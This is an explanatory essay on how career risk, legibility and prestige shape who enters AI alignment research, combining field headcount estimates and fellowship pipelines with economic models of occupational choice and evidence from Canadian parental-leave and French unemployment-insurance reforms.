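# Career risk and prestige as constraints on who enters AI alignment research

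## Alignment research as an occupation and the ways into it

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers the security of AI systems, their misuse, and related policy and law. The occupation is young. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact. Like most figures on the subject, these cover all of AI safety and do not count alignment researchers separately.

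### What the researchers do and who employs them

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* places the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models. Some test whether a model will deceive its users, some try to work out what its internal computations represent (interpretability), and some design safeguards meant to work even if the model is unsafe (control). They spend most of their day programming.

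Theoretical researchers reason about systems that may not exist yet, often by proving theorems. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists open problems by branch of mathematics to recruit mathematicians with no background in alignment. One problem involves two programs that can read each other's source code and must each choose whether to cooperate or betray. If each program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will, a theorem shows that they both cooperate, even though it might seem that each would wait forever for the other. Levine asks how long a proof the programs must be able to search for before this works in practice.

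Research leads choose the questions and manage a team. The vast majority of leads have a doctorate. Contributors carry out the research. Many are software engineers, and many have no doctorate.

Some alignment researchers work at companies that build AI, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits such as METR, which assesses whether new AI systems could cause catastrophes, or Redwood Research, which specialises in control. Universities house research groups led by professors, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have become employers more recently, including the UK through its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates the institute's technical staff at 50, the most of any organisation it lists, compared with 40 at Anthropic. Some researchers have no employer and live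 for months at a time on grants from foundations and charitable funds.

### From first interest to a post

A computer science student who hears a podcast about the risks of AI and wants to try alignment research can start in a weekend. The nonprofit Apart Research runs short research events open to anyone. More than 8,700 people have taken part, while its fellowship has taken a little over 100. The number of people drops after this first step, but many participants never wanted more than a weekend, so the drop doesn't show how many tried to continue and failed.

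The usual next step is a reading course. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, has trained more than 10,000 people. Its courses are free and online, and each takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several. People leave at this stage because they lose interest or have exams, not because anyone rejects them. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time technical programme whose organisers tried to prevent this by taking a bond of 150 Australian dollars from each participant. They paid back 165 to anyone who attended ten of the fourteen sessions and finished a project, and nineteen people did. During its technical course, BlueDot Impact also looks for promising participants and introduces them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships.

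A fellowship is a selective, time-limited programme that gives newcomers a mentor, a project and usually a stipend. Pivotal Research's early 2026 fellowship lasted nine weeks in London and paid £6,000 to £8,000, plus meals and help towards travel and accommodation. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what organisations in the field have published about hiring, Żurek (2026) observes that fellowships now seem to be the default way for researchers to enter the field.

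Applying to fellowships takes a lot of work. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records one undergraduate researcher's applications to seven programmes, which took about sixty hours in total. MATS, probably the best known of the fellowships, took 22 of those hours. The student filled in a general form and separate ones for individual mentors, sat a coding test, wrote a research proposal at one mentor's request, and got no offer. Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, set a five-hour exercise in which applicants form hypotheses on a given topic, run experiments and prepare a half-hour presentation. The student was offered a place and accepted it. SPAR, an unpaid online programme, first sent the student a rejection for every project. Two mentors who had interviewed the student then wrote to ask what had happened, and the student got a place.

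Most serious candidates probably drop out when they are rejected, since these programmes admit only a few percent of applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a field with far more applicants for fellowships, courses and projects than places. Yet Żurek found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so the shortage of places is only part of the explanation; organisers also turn down applicants who don't meet their standards. Programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, as cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) points out, and a student who finishes a degree in the wrong month may wait half a year for the next round. People in this position seldom write about it, but in December 2026 Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, described some months of applications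 in AI safety as "mostly unsuccessful, so far".

A student who gets into a fellowship receives a stipend for nine or twelve weeks. When it ends, the student has a project, perhaps half a paper, and no job. Some programmes extend the stay of some fellows. Otherwise the student can look for a grant from a funder such as BlueDot Impact, which supports people who are changing careers or starting projects. A grant gives the student time to finish the work and apply for jobs, but it comes with little of the supervision that a fellowship provides.

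People who have gone through this period report mixed experiences. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a fellowship in which the researcher got little done, partly because they lacked an early project and partly because they spent time on mathematics, where they were weak, rather than engineering, where they were strong. A later switch to interpretability did not go especially well either. *How I made my career choices* follows another researcher from a doctoral programme to MATS and an extension, then briefly to leading an independent group, and then to posts at two nonprofits in turn. Trying things out took about a year and a half and was "a bit bumpy", though the researcher thinks it was well worth it. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns newcomers to allow about a year for learning and job hunting and to make sure they can afford it. Those who cannot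 will drop out during this period or decide beforehand not to start.

The last step is getting hired. Alumni of the Pivotal fellowship have gone on to the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind and various nonprofits, and some to doctorates at Oxford or Stanford, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*. But a fellow who did well under a mentor may still not be what employers want. Żurek cites John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers and therefore choose people who can already work alone. People who aren't hired can still use their programming skills in ordinary technology jobs. It is hard to say how many people this happens to, because nobody seems to have published a count that tracks one group through all of these steps and records who left at each.

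### How many people there are

Żurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. 80,000 Hours cites a similar estimate, about 2,000, from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes. They expect only about 300 fellows in non-research programmes. McAleese estimated in September 2025 that the equivalent of 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. If these estimates are right, fellowships will turn out about twice as many people in 2026 as the whole field employed at the start of the year.

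The figures for new entrants and for the size of the field are both probably somewhat wrong. Finishing a fellowship does not make someone a new entrant, and some people do more than one. The student with the seven applications, for example, had a place at SPAR in the autumn before accepting Astra. The size of the field is a rough estimate. McAleese told readers that he had looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and what its staff had published, then made an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. Another thought that dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese agreed to work on adding the ones the reader named. The growth rate, 21 per cent a year for technical staff, needs even more caution, because his model gives every organisation its present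 headcount from the year it was founded, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

Estimates of the field's size also depend on who counts as a safety worker. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough tally for Bloomberg. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the result as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, with roughly 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. McAleese had put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15, but he counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Olson must have used a much broader definition, since hiring can hardly explain a thirteenfold difference within six months.

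The most recent figure is also the least precise. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, who heads BlueDot Impact, spoke of "something like two to three thousand people" working full time on making AI go well. Żurek had looked for a reliable headcount for 2026 that spring and found none. A total of two or three thousand is plausible if McAleese undercounted as badly as his readers suspected and the field has grown since, but it remains one informed person's impression. All of these figures are tiny compared with the industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 1.6 million job postings for AI development in the United States between 2010 and early 2026. That figure counts postings rather than people and covers sixteen years, but the difference in scale is still clear.

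Żurek's survey found that junior researchers are the only group in good supply. Senior researchers who could mentor them are scarce, and research managers are especially scarce. She also found unmet demand for security specialists, experienced heads of operations and people who combine technical and political skills. Only 30 to 60 people in the world decide on grants in AI safety. She found only anecdotal evidence about leaders and founders. Żurek acknowledges that she had been in the field for four months when she published, that there is little public material on policy hiring, and that much of her evidence comes from MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd, who see the field from the position of a large training programme.

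One could take her numbers to mean that little keeps people out. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* interprets them roughly that way, arguing that if 2,500 fellows finish in a year, junior researchers are the part of the supply least likely to run short. That seems fair for headcount, but it does not settle whether the people who come are the ones who would do the best work, or why experienced people stay away. A 40-year-old engineer with a good salary gives up more than a student does by spending a year on fellowships and grants, and may be less willing to be a beginner again.

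### Career risk, legibility and prestige

Career risk is the chance that trying an occupation leaves a person with worse career prospects than if they had never tried it. Low pay alone is not career risk. The risk materializes when, for example, a graduate turns down a software job for a fellowship, lives on a grant for six months, finds no post, and then discovers that employers prefer this year's graduates.

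Legibility is how easily someone outside a field can judge a person's ability or achievement in it. (Levine uses the word differently, for how well humans can understand the inside of an AI system.) 80,000 Hours gives the example of two people at a party, one who works as a technology expert in a senator's office and another who helps to organise an AI policy fellowship. The second may be doing the more useful job, but neither a stranger nor a recruiter reading a CV could tell.

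Prestige here means the rank that others give an occupation, employer or institution, apart from its pay. The researcher who wrote about moving between nonprofits would rather hold a senior position at a "less prestigious" organisation than a junior position at an established one. Many people would choose the junior position.

Career risk, prestige and legibility are easy to confuse because they often vary together. A permanent job maintaining a county council's payroll software carries little career risk and no prestige. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, has one of the most famous names in technology, but it runs only from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, after which the fellow needs another income. A job can also be prestigious without being legible. People outside pure mathematics can rarely judge a Princeton professor's theorems, but the title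 still impresses them.

Career risk, poor legibility and low prestige need different remedies. A longer contract lowers career risk but doesn't help a recruiter read a CV, while a recognised degree might help the recruiter without lowering the risk. The first question is whether these barriers keep out people who would have done good alignment research, or mostly people who were less suited to it or less committed. If they do keep good researchers out, the practical question is which changes would bring them in.

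## How risk enters the choice of an occupation

Whether career risk deters the best potential alignment researchers or mostly weaker ones depends on how people sort themselves among occupations. Economists usually study this sorting with a model that goes back to the Cambridge economist A. D. Roy. His version left out risk, which later economists added.

### Choosing by comparative advantage

Roy (1951), in *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings*, considered how people who can live by hunting or fishing would choose between them. Suppose Anna could earn $150 a day from fishing or $100 from hunting, while Ben could earn $60 from fishing or $80 from hunting. If both want to earn as much as they can, Anna fishes and Ben hunts. Anna would be the better hunter, but her comparative advantage is in fishing, because it pays her 50% more than hunting would, while it would pay Ben 25% less.

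Actual pay is $70 a day higher in fishing than in hunting, but Ben, a hunter, would lose $20 by switching. According to *Roy Model Simple Case*, a course reading from Duke University, economists of Roy's time took such a gap as an estimate of what a hunter would gain by switching. Comparisons between alignment salaries and other technology salaries also don't show what a person would gain or lose by switching, because people chose which group to be in.

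The model also shows when an occupation fails to attract the people who are best at it. In the version that Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, teaches at MIT, the logarithm of a person's pay in an occupation is μ + ε. Here μ is the average for the whole population, and ε is the amount by which the person's own skill raises or lowers it. Someone picks alignment over industry if

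ε(alignment) − ε(industry) > μ(industry) − μ(alignment).

If skills follow a normal distribution, the people who pick alignment are better at it than the average person would be whenever

σ(alignment) / σ(industry) > ρ,

where σ is the spread of ε in each occupation and ρ is the correlation between the two skills. Say that pay varies half as much with skill in alignment as it does in industry. Once the correlation passes 0.5, alignment gets people who are below average at alignment. The most talented could do either job well, and industry rewards their talent more.

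Williams (2015), in the lecture notes *Self-selection*, describes a parallel in migration. The United States tends to attract people from the top of another country's skill range if it rewards skill more steeply than that country does, and from the bottom if it rewards skill less steeply. Autor shows that two occupations can't both end up with workers who are below average at them, since that would require a correlation above 1.

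Heckman (2021) shows in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model* that a pay rise increases the average skill in an occupation that had been attracting people of below-average skill, and reduces it in one that had been attracting people of above-average skill. So if the best potential alignment researchers now work in industry, better pay in alignment would bring in stronger people than those already there. If the field already has the best, the newcomers would be weaker on average, though they might still do useful work. Salaries alone are not enough to tell which is the case. The model also measures skill by what employers pay for, which isn't quite what a research director would mean by it.

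Heckman's general version adds uncertainty and a cost of entry. People choose the occupation with the highest expected pay minus cost, given what they know at the time, and some later regret their choice.

### Extra pay for bad jobs and lower pay for good ones

People also care about what a job is like. A compensating differential is the extra pay an employer must offer to fill a job with a bad feature, or the pay that workers give up for a good one. Suppose an engineer would be equally happy earning $120,000 at an advertising company or $100,000 in a permanent alignment post. If she wants another $15,000 to accept a contract that ends after a year, a nonprofit offering such contracts must pay her $115,000. Pay must also rise with the size of the field, because a field that needs two thousand people has to attract some who find the subject only fairly interesting, while one that needs twenty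 can hire the keenest for less.

The theory is plausible, but earnings data have not supported it well. Charles Brown noted in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1980 that studies of pay policies inside firms had found the pay differences it predicts, but studies of individual earnings had given "rather limited support". One likely reason is that workers in high demand can get both good pay and good conditions, so across the workforce bad conditions often come with low pay. A low salary in alignment is therefore weak evidence that the person earning it loves the work.

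*The Wealth Effect in Occupational Choice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, argues that people with more non-work income are more likely to choose pleasant, low-paid jobs and, when pay is uncertain, risky, high-paid ones. Alignment has jobs of both kinds, so family money could help people enter the field.

### A gamble on alignment

Heckman's rule compares expected pay, so it treats a certain $120,000 as equal to an even chance of $40,000 or $200,000. Most people would take the certain sum. Economists explain this by assuming that each extra dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing, or utility, than the one before. A risk-averse person therefore values a gamble at less than its average payout. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure income that the person would value equally.

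A hypothetical engineer with a safe job at $120,000 is thinking of moving into alignment. The move has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a post at $200,000. Otherwise the engineer returns to ordinary work at $80,000, a return penalty of $40,000. These sums are average yearly pay over the rest of a career. They are illustrative, as are all the figures in the calculations below.

The average outcome is 0.4 × $200,000 + 0.6 × $80,000 = $128,000. A risk-neutral engineer, who cares only about the average, makes the move.

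A cautious engineer might have logarithmic utility, which means that a 10 per cent raise is equally welcome at any income. The certainty equivalent is then

200,000^0.4 × 80,000^0.6 ≈ $115,400,

and this engineer stays put.

Relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility. For a very cautious engineer with a value of 3, the certainty equivalent is

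(0.4 × 200,000^−2 + 0.6 × 80,000^−2)^(−1/2) ≈ $98,200.

On a salary of $120,000, the cautious engineer would pay about $600 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $12,000, and the very cautious engineer would pay about $1,800.

All three engineers have the same skills and prospects, but only the risk-neutral one enters. In this example, risk aversion keeps out people who may be just as good as those who enter.

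### Two ways to spend $12,000

A funder who wants more of these engineers could insure them by topping up the pay of anyone who fails from $80,000 to $100,000. Since 60 per cent fail, this costs an average of $12,000 per person who tries. The funder could instead give $12,000 to everyone who tries, whether or not they fail. The table shows what the move into alignment is worth to each engineer under each scheme, compared with the safe job's $120,000.

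| Engineer | No help | $100,000 after failure | $12,000 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $128,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Cautious (logarithmic utility) | $115,400 | $131,950 | $128,500 |
| Very cautious (relative risk aversion of 3) | $98,200 | $119,500 | $112,000 |

Insurance helps both cautious engineers more than giving everyone $12,000 does, because it pays out only when they end up earning $80,000. When everyone gets $12,000, $4,800 of the average cost per engineer goes to those who end up earning $200,000. An extra dollar is worth two and a half times as much at $80,000 as at $200,000 to the cautious engineer, and almost sixteen times as much to the very cautious one. The risk-neutral engineer has no preference between the two schemes.

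The cautious engineer now enters under either scheme. The very cautious one still stays out, though insurance narrows the gap to about $500. Failure would still mean earning $20,000 less than in the safe job, and it is still the more likely result. To bring this person in, the funder would have to either raise pay after failure to about $100,500, at an average cost of $12,300, or give everyone about $19,100.

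Insurance has drawbacks that the table leaves out. People with less to fear from failure may work less hard to avoid it, and a funder may struggle to tell a failed attempt from a half-hearted one. Insurance also attracts people with poorer prospects. Without help, the risk-neutral engineer needs at least a 33 per cent chance of success to make the move worthwhile. The $12,000 payment lowers that to 23 per cent and insurance lowers it to 20 per cent, but insuring people with a lower chance of success costs more than $12,000 each. For the very cautious engineer, the required chance falls from 66 per cent to 51 per cent with the payment and 41 per cent with insurance. The funder gains a good deal if that engineer is a gifted researcher, but a funder who can't tell gifted applicants from hopeful ones will pay for both.

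### Occupations as experiments

In practice people can try an occupation and leave, whereas the example so far has treated the engineer's choice as final. Jovanovic built this possibility into a 1979 theory of job changes, which assumes that nobody knows beforehand how productive a worker will be in a particular job. The worker and the employer learn this over time, and those who are badly matched move on.

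Five years later Robert Miller applied similar reasoning to the order in which people try jobs. He treated the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler must decide how long to keep testing each of several slot machines with unknown payouts. A machine with uncertain payouts can be worth trying even if its average looks poor, because the gambler can stop after bad results and keep playing after good ones. What the gambler learns is most valuable when many rounds remain.

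Suppose that an ordinary job pays $120,000 a year, or $1.2 million over ten years. A trial year in alignment pays $60,000. After it, the person has a 30 per cent chance of a post at $160,000 a year and otherwise goes back to the ordinary job at full pay. For someone risk-neutral, ignoring interest, the trial is worth

$60,000 + 9 × (0.3 × $160,000 + 0.7 × $120,000) = $1.248 million.

The trial year costs $60,000 in lost pay, and the chance of a better post is worth an average of $12,000 in each of the nine years after it. The plan would be a bad one if those who failed had to stay at $60,000 a year, because it would then be worth only $870,000. The option to go back is therefore worth $378,000.

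That option loses value quickly if employers penalise people who return. If the ordinary job pays $110,000 after a failed trial, the plan is worth $1.185 million, which is less than never trying. A penalty of about $7,600 a year cancels the gain. If the $10,000 penalty lasts only three years, the plan is worth $1.227 million, which is still more than never trying.

The value of a trial also depends on how quickly the person learns from it. The researcher who went from a doctoral programme through MATS to two nonprofits spent about a year and a half trying things out. With full return, a trial of that length is worth $1.212 million, compared with $1.176 million for a two-year trial. Older people have less time to benefit, and for someone with six working years left, a one-year trial only breaks even.

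Most of the evidence on such trials comes from self-employment. Earlier studies had found that entrepreneurs earned less than similar employees and bore more risk, which made their choice hard to explain. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argued that these studies had missed the value of being able to try self-employment and stop. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, he analysed records of 5,415 people from 1980 to 2012 and found that almost 52 per cent of periods of self-employment lasted less than two years. People who had tried self-employment earned slightly more over their lives than people who never had. Manso matched people on characteristics he could observe, so part of that difference could still come from unobserved differences between the two groups.

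Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, tried to separate the two explanations with a model of choices over a working life, fitted to data on just under 7,000 American men. They estimated that an average man of 30 would earn 6.6 per cent less after tax over his life if he had to remain self-employed than if he stayed an employee, but 0.8 per cent more if he could switch back whenever he liked. Moderate start-up costs, which the comparison leaves out, could eliminate that gain. The benefit of trying self-employment fell with age, mostly after 50.

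Dillon and Stanton also simulated a subsidy for trying self-employment. A fixed subsidy had the most effect on low earners, but the gains were largest when the most able employees tried self-employment. A fellowship stipend has the same difficulty, since £8,000 may persuade a student but probably not a senior engineer.

Researchers disagree about how easily people can return to employment after running a business. In *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016) cite a growing body of research showing that people who return end up on a worse career path. Employers generally reward past self-employment less than past employment, and looking for a job takes time and money. This is compatible with Manso's results if, for most people, the penalty is smaller than the benefit of trying. In their own study, Gottlieb and colleagues found that Canadian mothers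 whose right to return to their old jobs lasted longer were more likely to start businesses.

People sometimes arrange such insurance for themselves. Four students at the Wharton business school founded the glasses company Warby Parker while still taking part in campus recruitment. Gottlieb and colleagues recount that all four had accepted jobs to start after graduation in case the company looked unpromising. Few engineers in their thirties can get an employer to hold a job for them this way.

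### The value of the mission

Many people consider alignment because they think it is important, and would accept lower pay to do it. The simplest model of this adds a sum of money to the outcomes in which they do the work. In the gamble with the $200,000 post, the cautious engineer enters if a career in alignment is worth at least an extra $20,500 a year to them.

No income after success is high enough to persuade the very cautious engineer to enter. With relative risk aversion of 3, even unlimited income after success would raise the certainty equivalent only to about $103,300, because this engineer gives so much weight to the 60 per cent chance of living on $80,000. Passion for the mission can't overcome that if it adds value only when the engineer succeeds. This engineer would enter only if the attempt itself were worth about $19,100 a year whatever the outcome, for example through the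 satisfaction of having tried. Otherwise the funder has to make failure less costly.

Treating meaning as money has problems. Satisfaction can't cover living expenses, and a person may be willing to take risks with how much good their work does while being careful about their own income. Tastes also vary a lot. Dillon and Stanton estimate that 15 per cent of men got a benefit from self-employment beyond the pay, and that most would have needed substantial compensation to work for themselves. They warn that these estimates also reflect differences in opportunities and in access to health insurance. Likewise, people who turn down alignment work may care about it a great deal but have no savings.

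### What the model leaves out

The example gives the engineer a 40 per cent chance of success, but real applicants don't know their chance. The cautious engineer needs at least 44 per cent to take the gamble, so one who guesses that the chance is between 30 and 50 per cent can't tell whether to go. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that a new business's odds of success can't be known until someone has invested in it. Even professional investors can't pick the winners. They lose money on most of their investments and make their returns on the rare great success, which is possible because they hold many investments at once, whereas an engineer has only one career. The chance of success also depends on how many others try. If more than 2,000 people finish fellowships in 2026 and the number of posts grows slowly, each of them will have a lower chance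 than a similar person had a few years ago.

Household finances change the calculation even for people with the same attitude to risk. Suppose the cautious engineer must spend $50,000 a year on rent and childcare, and judges each outcome by what is left. The certainty equivalent of the move falls from $115,400 to $107,100. If the engineer instead has no such commitments and shares a household with a partner who earns $100,000, it rises to about $120,800, just enough to make the move worthwhile. A recruiter who met both engineers might mistake this difference in finances for a difference in how much they care about AI safety.

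The model also assumes that employers can see how good a researcher is, an assumption that economists drop in models of signalling.

Finally, people may be wrong about pay. If the risk-neutral engineer thinks that a successful alignment researcher earns $160,000 when the true figure is $200,000, the move seems worth only $112,000 instead of $128,000. The engineer then stays in the safe job and gives up an average of $8,000 a year.

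## Evidence that career risk, debt and wealth change what people choose

If career risk keeps people out of an occupation, more of them should enter when someone else bears part of the risk. Because people choose their own occupations, the best evidence comes from rule changes that reduced what some people would lose by failing, but not what others much like them would lose. None of this evidence concerns AI researchers, and most of it is about people deciding whether to start a business.

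### A longer right to return in Canada

Gottlieb and colleagues (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2022) used a change of this kind to study Canadian mothers. Until the end of 2000, nine of Canada's ten provinces let a new mother return to her job after at most 18 to 35 weeks of leave, depending on the province. They raised the limit to at least 52 weeks for births on or after 31 December 2000, an average gain of about five and a half months. Mothers who gave birth even a day earlier got no extra leave. The longer leave let a mother spend part of the year testing a business idea and return to her old job if the idea looked poor.

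The provinces announced the longer job protection in November 2000 at the earliest, when all of these mothers were already pregnant. Some might still have delayed a birth by a few days, but the researchers found no significant jump in births after the cutoff. Mothers on either side of the cutoff had similar ages, education and ethnicity, so which side a mother fell on was close to random.

The researchers fitted one trend line to parents whose child arrived before the cutoff and another to those whose child arrived after it, then measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. This is a regression discontinuity design. A cutoff at the turn of the year creates a difficulty, because tax rules and school-entry rules may change on the same date. Fathers helped to solve it. They could legally share the longer leave but hardly ever did, while a new tax rule would have affected them as well.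 The estimate is therefore

effect = (mothers after − mothers before) − (fathers after − fathers before),

where each term is the share of entrepreneurs at the cutoff.

The data came from the 2006 census and covered 86,565 parents (46,545 mothers and 40,020 fathers) who had their first child within 60 days of the cutoff. These counts are weighted because only one household in five received the long census form, and nearer 17,000 parents answered it. Gottlieb and colleagues counted parents as entrepreneurs if they got at least half their income from self-employment, as 4.2 per cent of the mothers did.

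Five years after the birth, longer leave had raised that share by 1.9 percentage points, or about 45 per cent relative to the 4.2 per cent, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 11 to 80 per cent. The effect was larger in provinces that had extended leave more, such as Alberta, which added 34 weeks while Ontario added 17. The researchers found no similar jump around 31 December in other years.

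Many of the added businesses were substantial. The share of mothers running an incorporated business rose by 1.6 percentage points, and the share running a business with paid employees rose by 1.5 points. The reform may also have increased the share running a business without employees, but that estimate, 1.2 points, was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The researchers used annual tax records to track what happened in between. They looked only at parents who had lived entirely on wages before the birth, and counted anyone with any self-employment income as an entrepreneur. On this looser definition, the effect reached 6.0 points in 2003 and fell to 2.8 by 2005, presumably because some of the businesses closed. One would expect this decline if people were using the leave to try something they might abandon.

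### Whether career risk was the reason

A longer leave gives a mother more security, but it also gives her more months away from work, in which she might discover an idea or a taste for independence. Gottlieb and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using each industry's return penalty, the pay lost by people who leave for self-employment and later go back to a wage. They measured it by comparing the change in pay of people who returned after four years of self-employment with that of people who stayed in employment throughout. They then estimated the effect of longer leave separately for mothers who had worked in industries with above-median and below-median penalties.

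The effect came mostly from women in industries with a high return penalty. In 2002 it was about 7.6 points for them and 2.4 points for the others, and in 2003 it was about 12 points and close to zero. Women who would lose little by leaving and coming back could have quit to try a business before the reform, so the new right helped them much less than it helped women in high-penalty industries. If extra time at home had been the cause, the return penalty should not have mattered.

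The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 8.7 per cent of mothers counted as self-employed on the looser definition, which makes an effect of 12 percentage points hard to take literally, and the 2004 estimate for women from low-penalty industries was negative. Industries with high penalties may also differ in other ways, for example by employing more people whose skills suit self-employment. But the direction gets some support from another finding. Among mothers who stayed in employment, those with longer leave were no more likely to change industry, whereas one might have expected more of them to do so if time away had made them rethink their careers.

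The effect of job protection is hard to separate from that of money, because the federal government extended its payments to parents on leave from 25 weeks to 50 at the same time. The payments replaced 55 per cent of earnings, up to 413 Canadian dollars a week. Quebec offers a partial check, because it had long protected jobs for 70 weeks and only the payments changed there. The researchers found no significant effect on entrepreneurship in Quebec, but the sample is small and its margin of error just includes the 1.9-point effect found elsewhere. They also could not tell whether job protection would have worked without the payments. They suspect that a secure job to return to helps most when people can cover their living costs in the meantime.

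### What does not carry over to young researchers

The mothers were about 27 on average when they gave birth, close to the age of many fellowship applicants. But the reform helped those who had a job to go back to, and a student applying for a first fellowship has none. The study is more relevant to a 30-year-old engineer with a good job and a slight interest in leaving it. Students may already have some of the same protection. UVA Darden, the business school where Xu teaches, points out that full-time MBA students can spend two years away from employment without being penalised, and something similar may be true of a doctoral student who spends a summer on alignment.

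A Canadian mother who decided to work for herself could start without anyone selecting her, but someone who wants to do alignment research has to be accepted by a mentor, funder or employer. If the number of places stays the same, lower career risk will bring more applicants and may change who gets in, but it won't increase the number of researchers.

The reason for the leave matters too. Nearly all new mothers take maternity leave, so an employer learns nothing about a woman's commitment to her job when she takes it. But an engineer who asks for a year off to try another field reveals that he is thinking of leaving. He might get his job back but wait longer for his next promotion.

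Finally, the Canadian data show that more women started businesses and that a good number of these lasted. They don't show whether the women who started a business because of the longer leave were as good at running one as those who would have done so anyway. For alignment research, where a few strong people may matter more than many average ones, the ability of the people who enter is at least as important as how many there are.

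### Insurance for unemployed founders in France

*Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) examines a French reform that took effect in July 2001, although unemployment offices did little to publicise it until 2002. Before the reform, unemployed people who started a business lost their remaining benefits, even if the business failed. Afterwards, they kept their claim to those benefits for up to three years, and the unemployment agency topped up a low business income to roughly the level of the benefit. Someone entitled to €1,200 a month whose business brought in €500 would receive a top-up of about €700. Someone certain to earn €2,000 gained nothing, so the reform made starting a business more attractive only to people who were unsure how it would go.

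Because the reform applied to the whole country at once, the researchers compared industries. Unemployed people mostly start very small businesses, so the reform was likely to have more effect in industries where sole proprietors had made up a large share of new firms, such as taxi driving, than in film production or property development. The researchers ranked 290 industries by this share. After the reform, the number of new firms grew by 12 to 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries with the highest shares than in the quarter with the lowest.

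The number of extra founders this represents is less clear. Gottlieb and colleagues cite the French study as finding a 58 per cent increase in firms started by unemployed people, from about 5,700 a month to about 9,000. That figure compares 2002 with 2006, and other things changed over those years. Hombert and colleagues use the comparison between industries to attribute about 1,000 extra firms a month to the reform. They consider this conservative because it assumes that the less exposed half of industries did not respond. If unemployed people started all 1,000, the increase was about 18 per cent. The true increase is probably between these two percentages.

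Hombert and colleagues describe two possibilities for the quality of the founders whom insurance adds. If people differ widely in ability and know how good they are, the best will start businesses even without insurance, and insurance will attract the weaker ones. If people are fairly similar in ability and success is hard to predict, insurance will attract many cautious people who are about as capable as existing founders.

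Their results favour the second possibility. Before the reform, 25 per cent of new firms hired someone within two years and 16 per cent closed. Neither figure changed significantly in the most exposed industries compared with the least exposed. The researchers could rule out a relative fall in hiring of 2.5 percentage points.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the added founders made up only about one in eight of the new founders in those industries. Even if they did much worse than the rest, the average would change little. A fall of 2.5 points in the share of new founders who hired anyone would mean that the added founders were about 20 points less likely to hire. Hombert and colleagues' best estimate is that they were 7 points less likely to hire, but that their businesses were also less likely to close, with 10 per cent closing within two years compared with 17 per cent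 of the others. So the reform probably didn't produce many hopeless businesses, though the people it drew in may have had more modest aims.

The researchers also found no change in founders' education or hiring plans. But their later figures came from a survey in the first half of 2002, before the main publicity campaign that September, so the survey would have missed most of the people who responded to the reform.

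New firms also took business from old ones. Hombert and colleagues estimate that small established firms in the most exposed industries lost about 8,000 jobs a year, while the new firms created between 9,000 and 24,000. The economy still gained, because the new firms added about €7,000 more in value per worker each year than the shrinking firms they displaced. Displacement could be worse in alignment if the number of posts grows slowly, because an insured newcomer who gets a post may take it from someone else. The field would then gain only if the newcomer were the better researcher.

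The French founders were already out of work, so the reform protected their income if the business failed rather than protecting them from losing a job. This is much like the top-up for failed attempts in the engineer's example. A graduate living on savings between a fellowship and a first post is in a similar position to the founders. But ability may well vary more in research than in masonry or taxi driving. If so, by Hombert and colleagues' reasoning, insurance would attract fewer and less able people.

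### Student debt and first jobs

Many graduates considering alignment research have never had a job to give up, but some have student loans to repay. In the early 2000s, a highly selective university replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants, so later aid recipients graduated with less debt. Rothstein and Rouse (2007) used this change to estimate how debt affects graduates' first jobs. In the published version of the paper, *Constrained After College*, they concluded that debt led graduates to choose jobs with substantially higher salaries and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest jobs.

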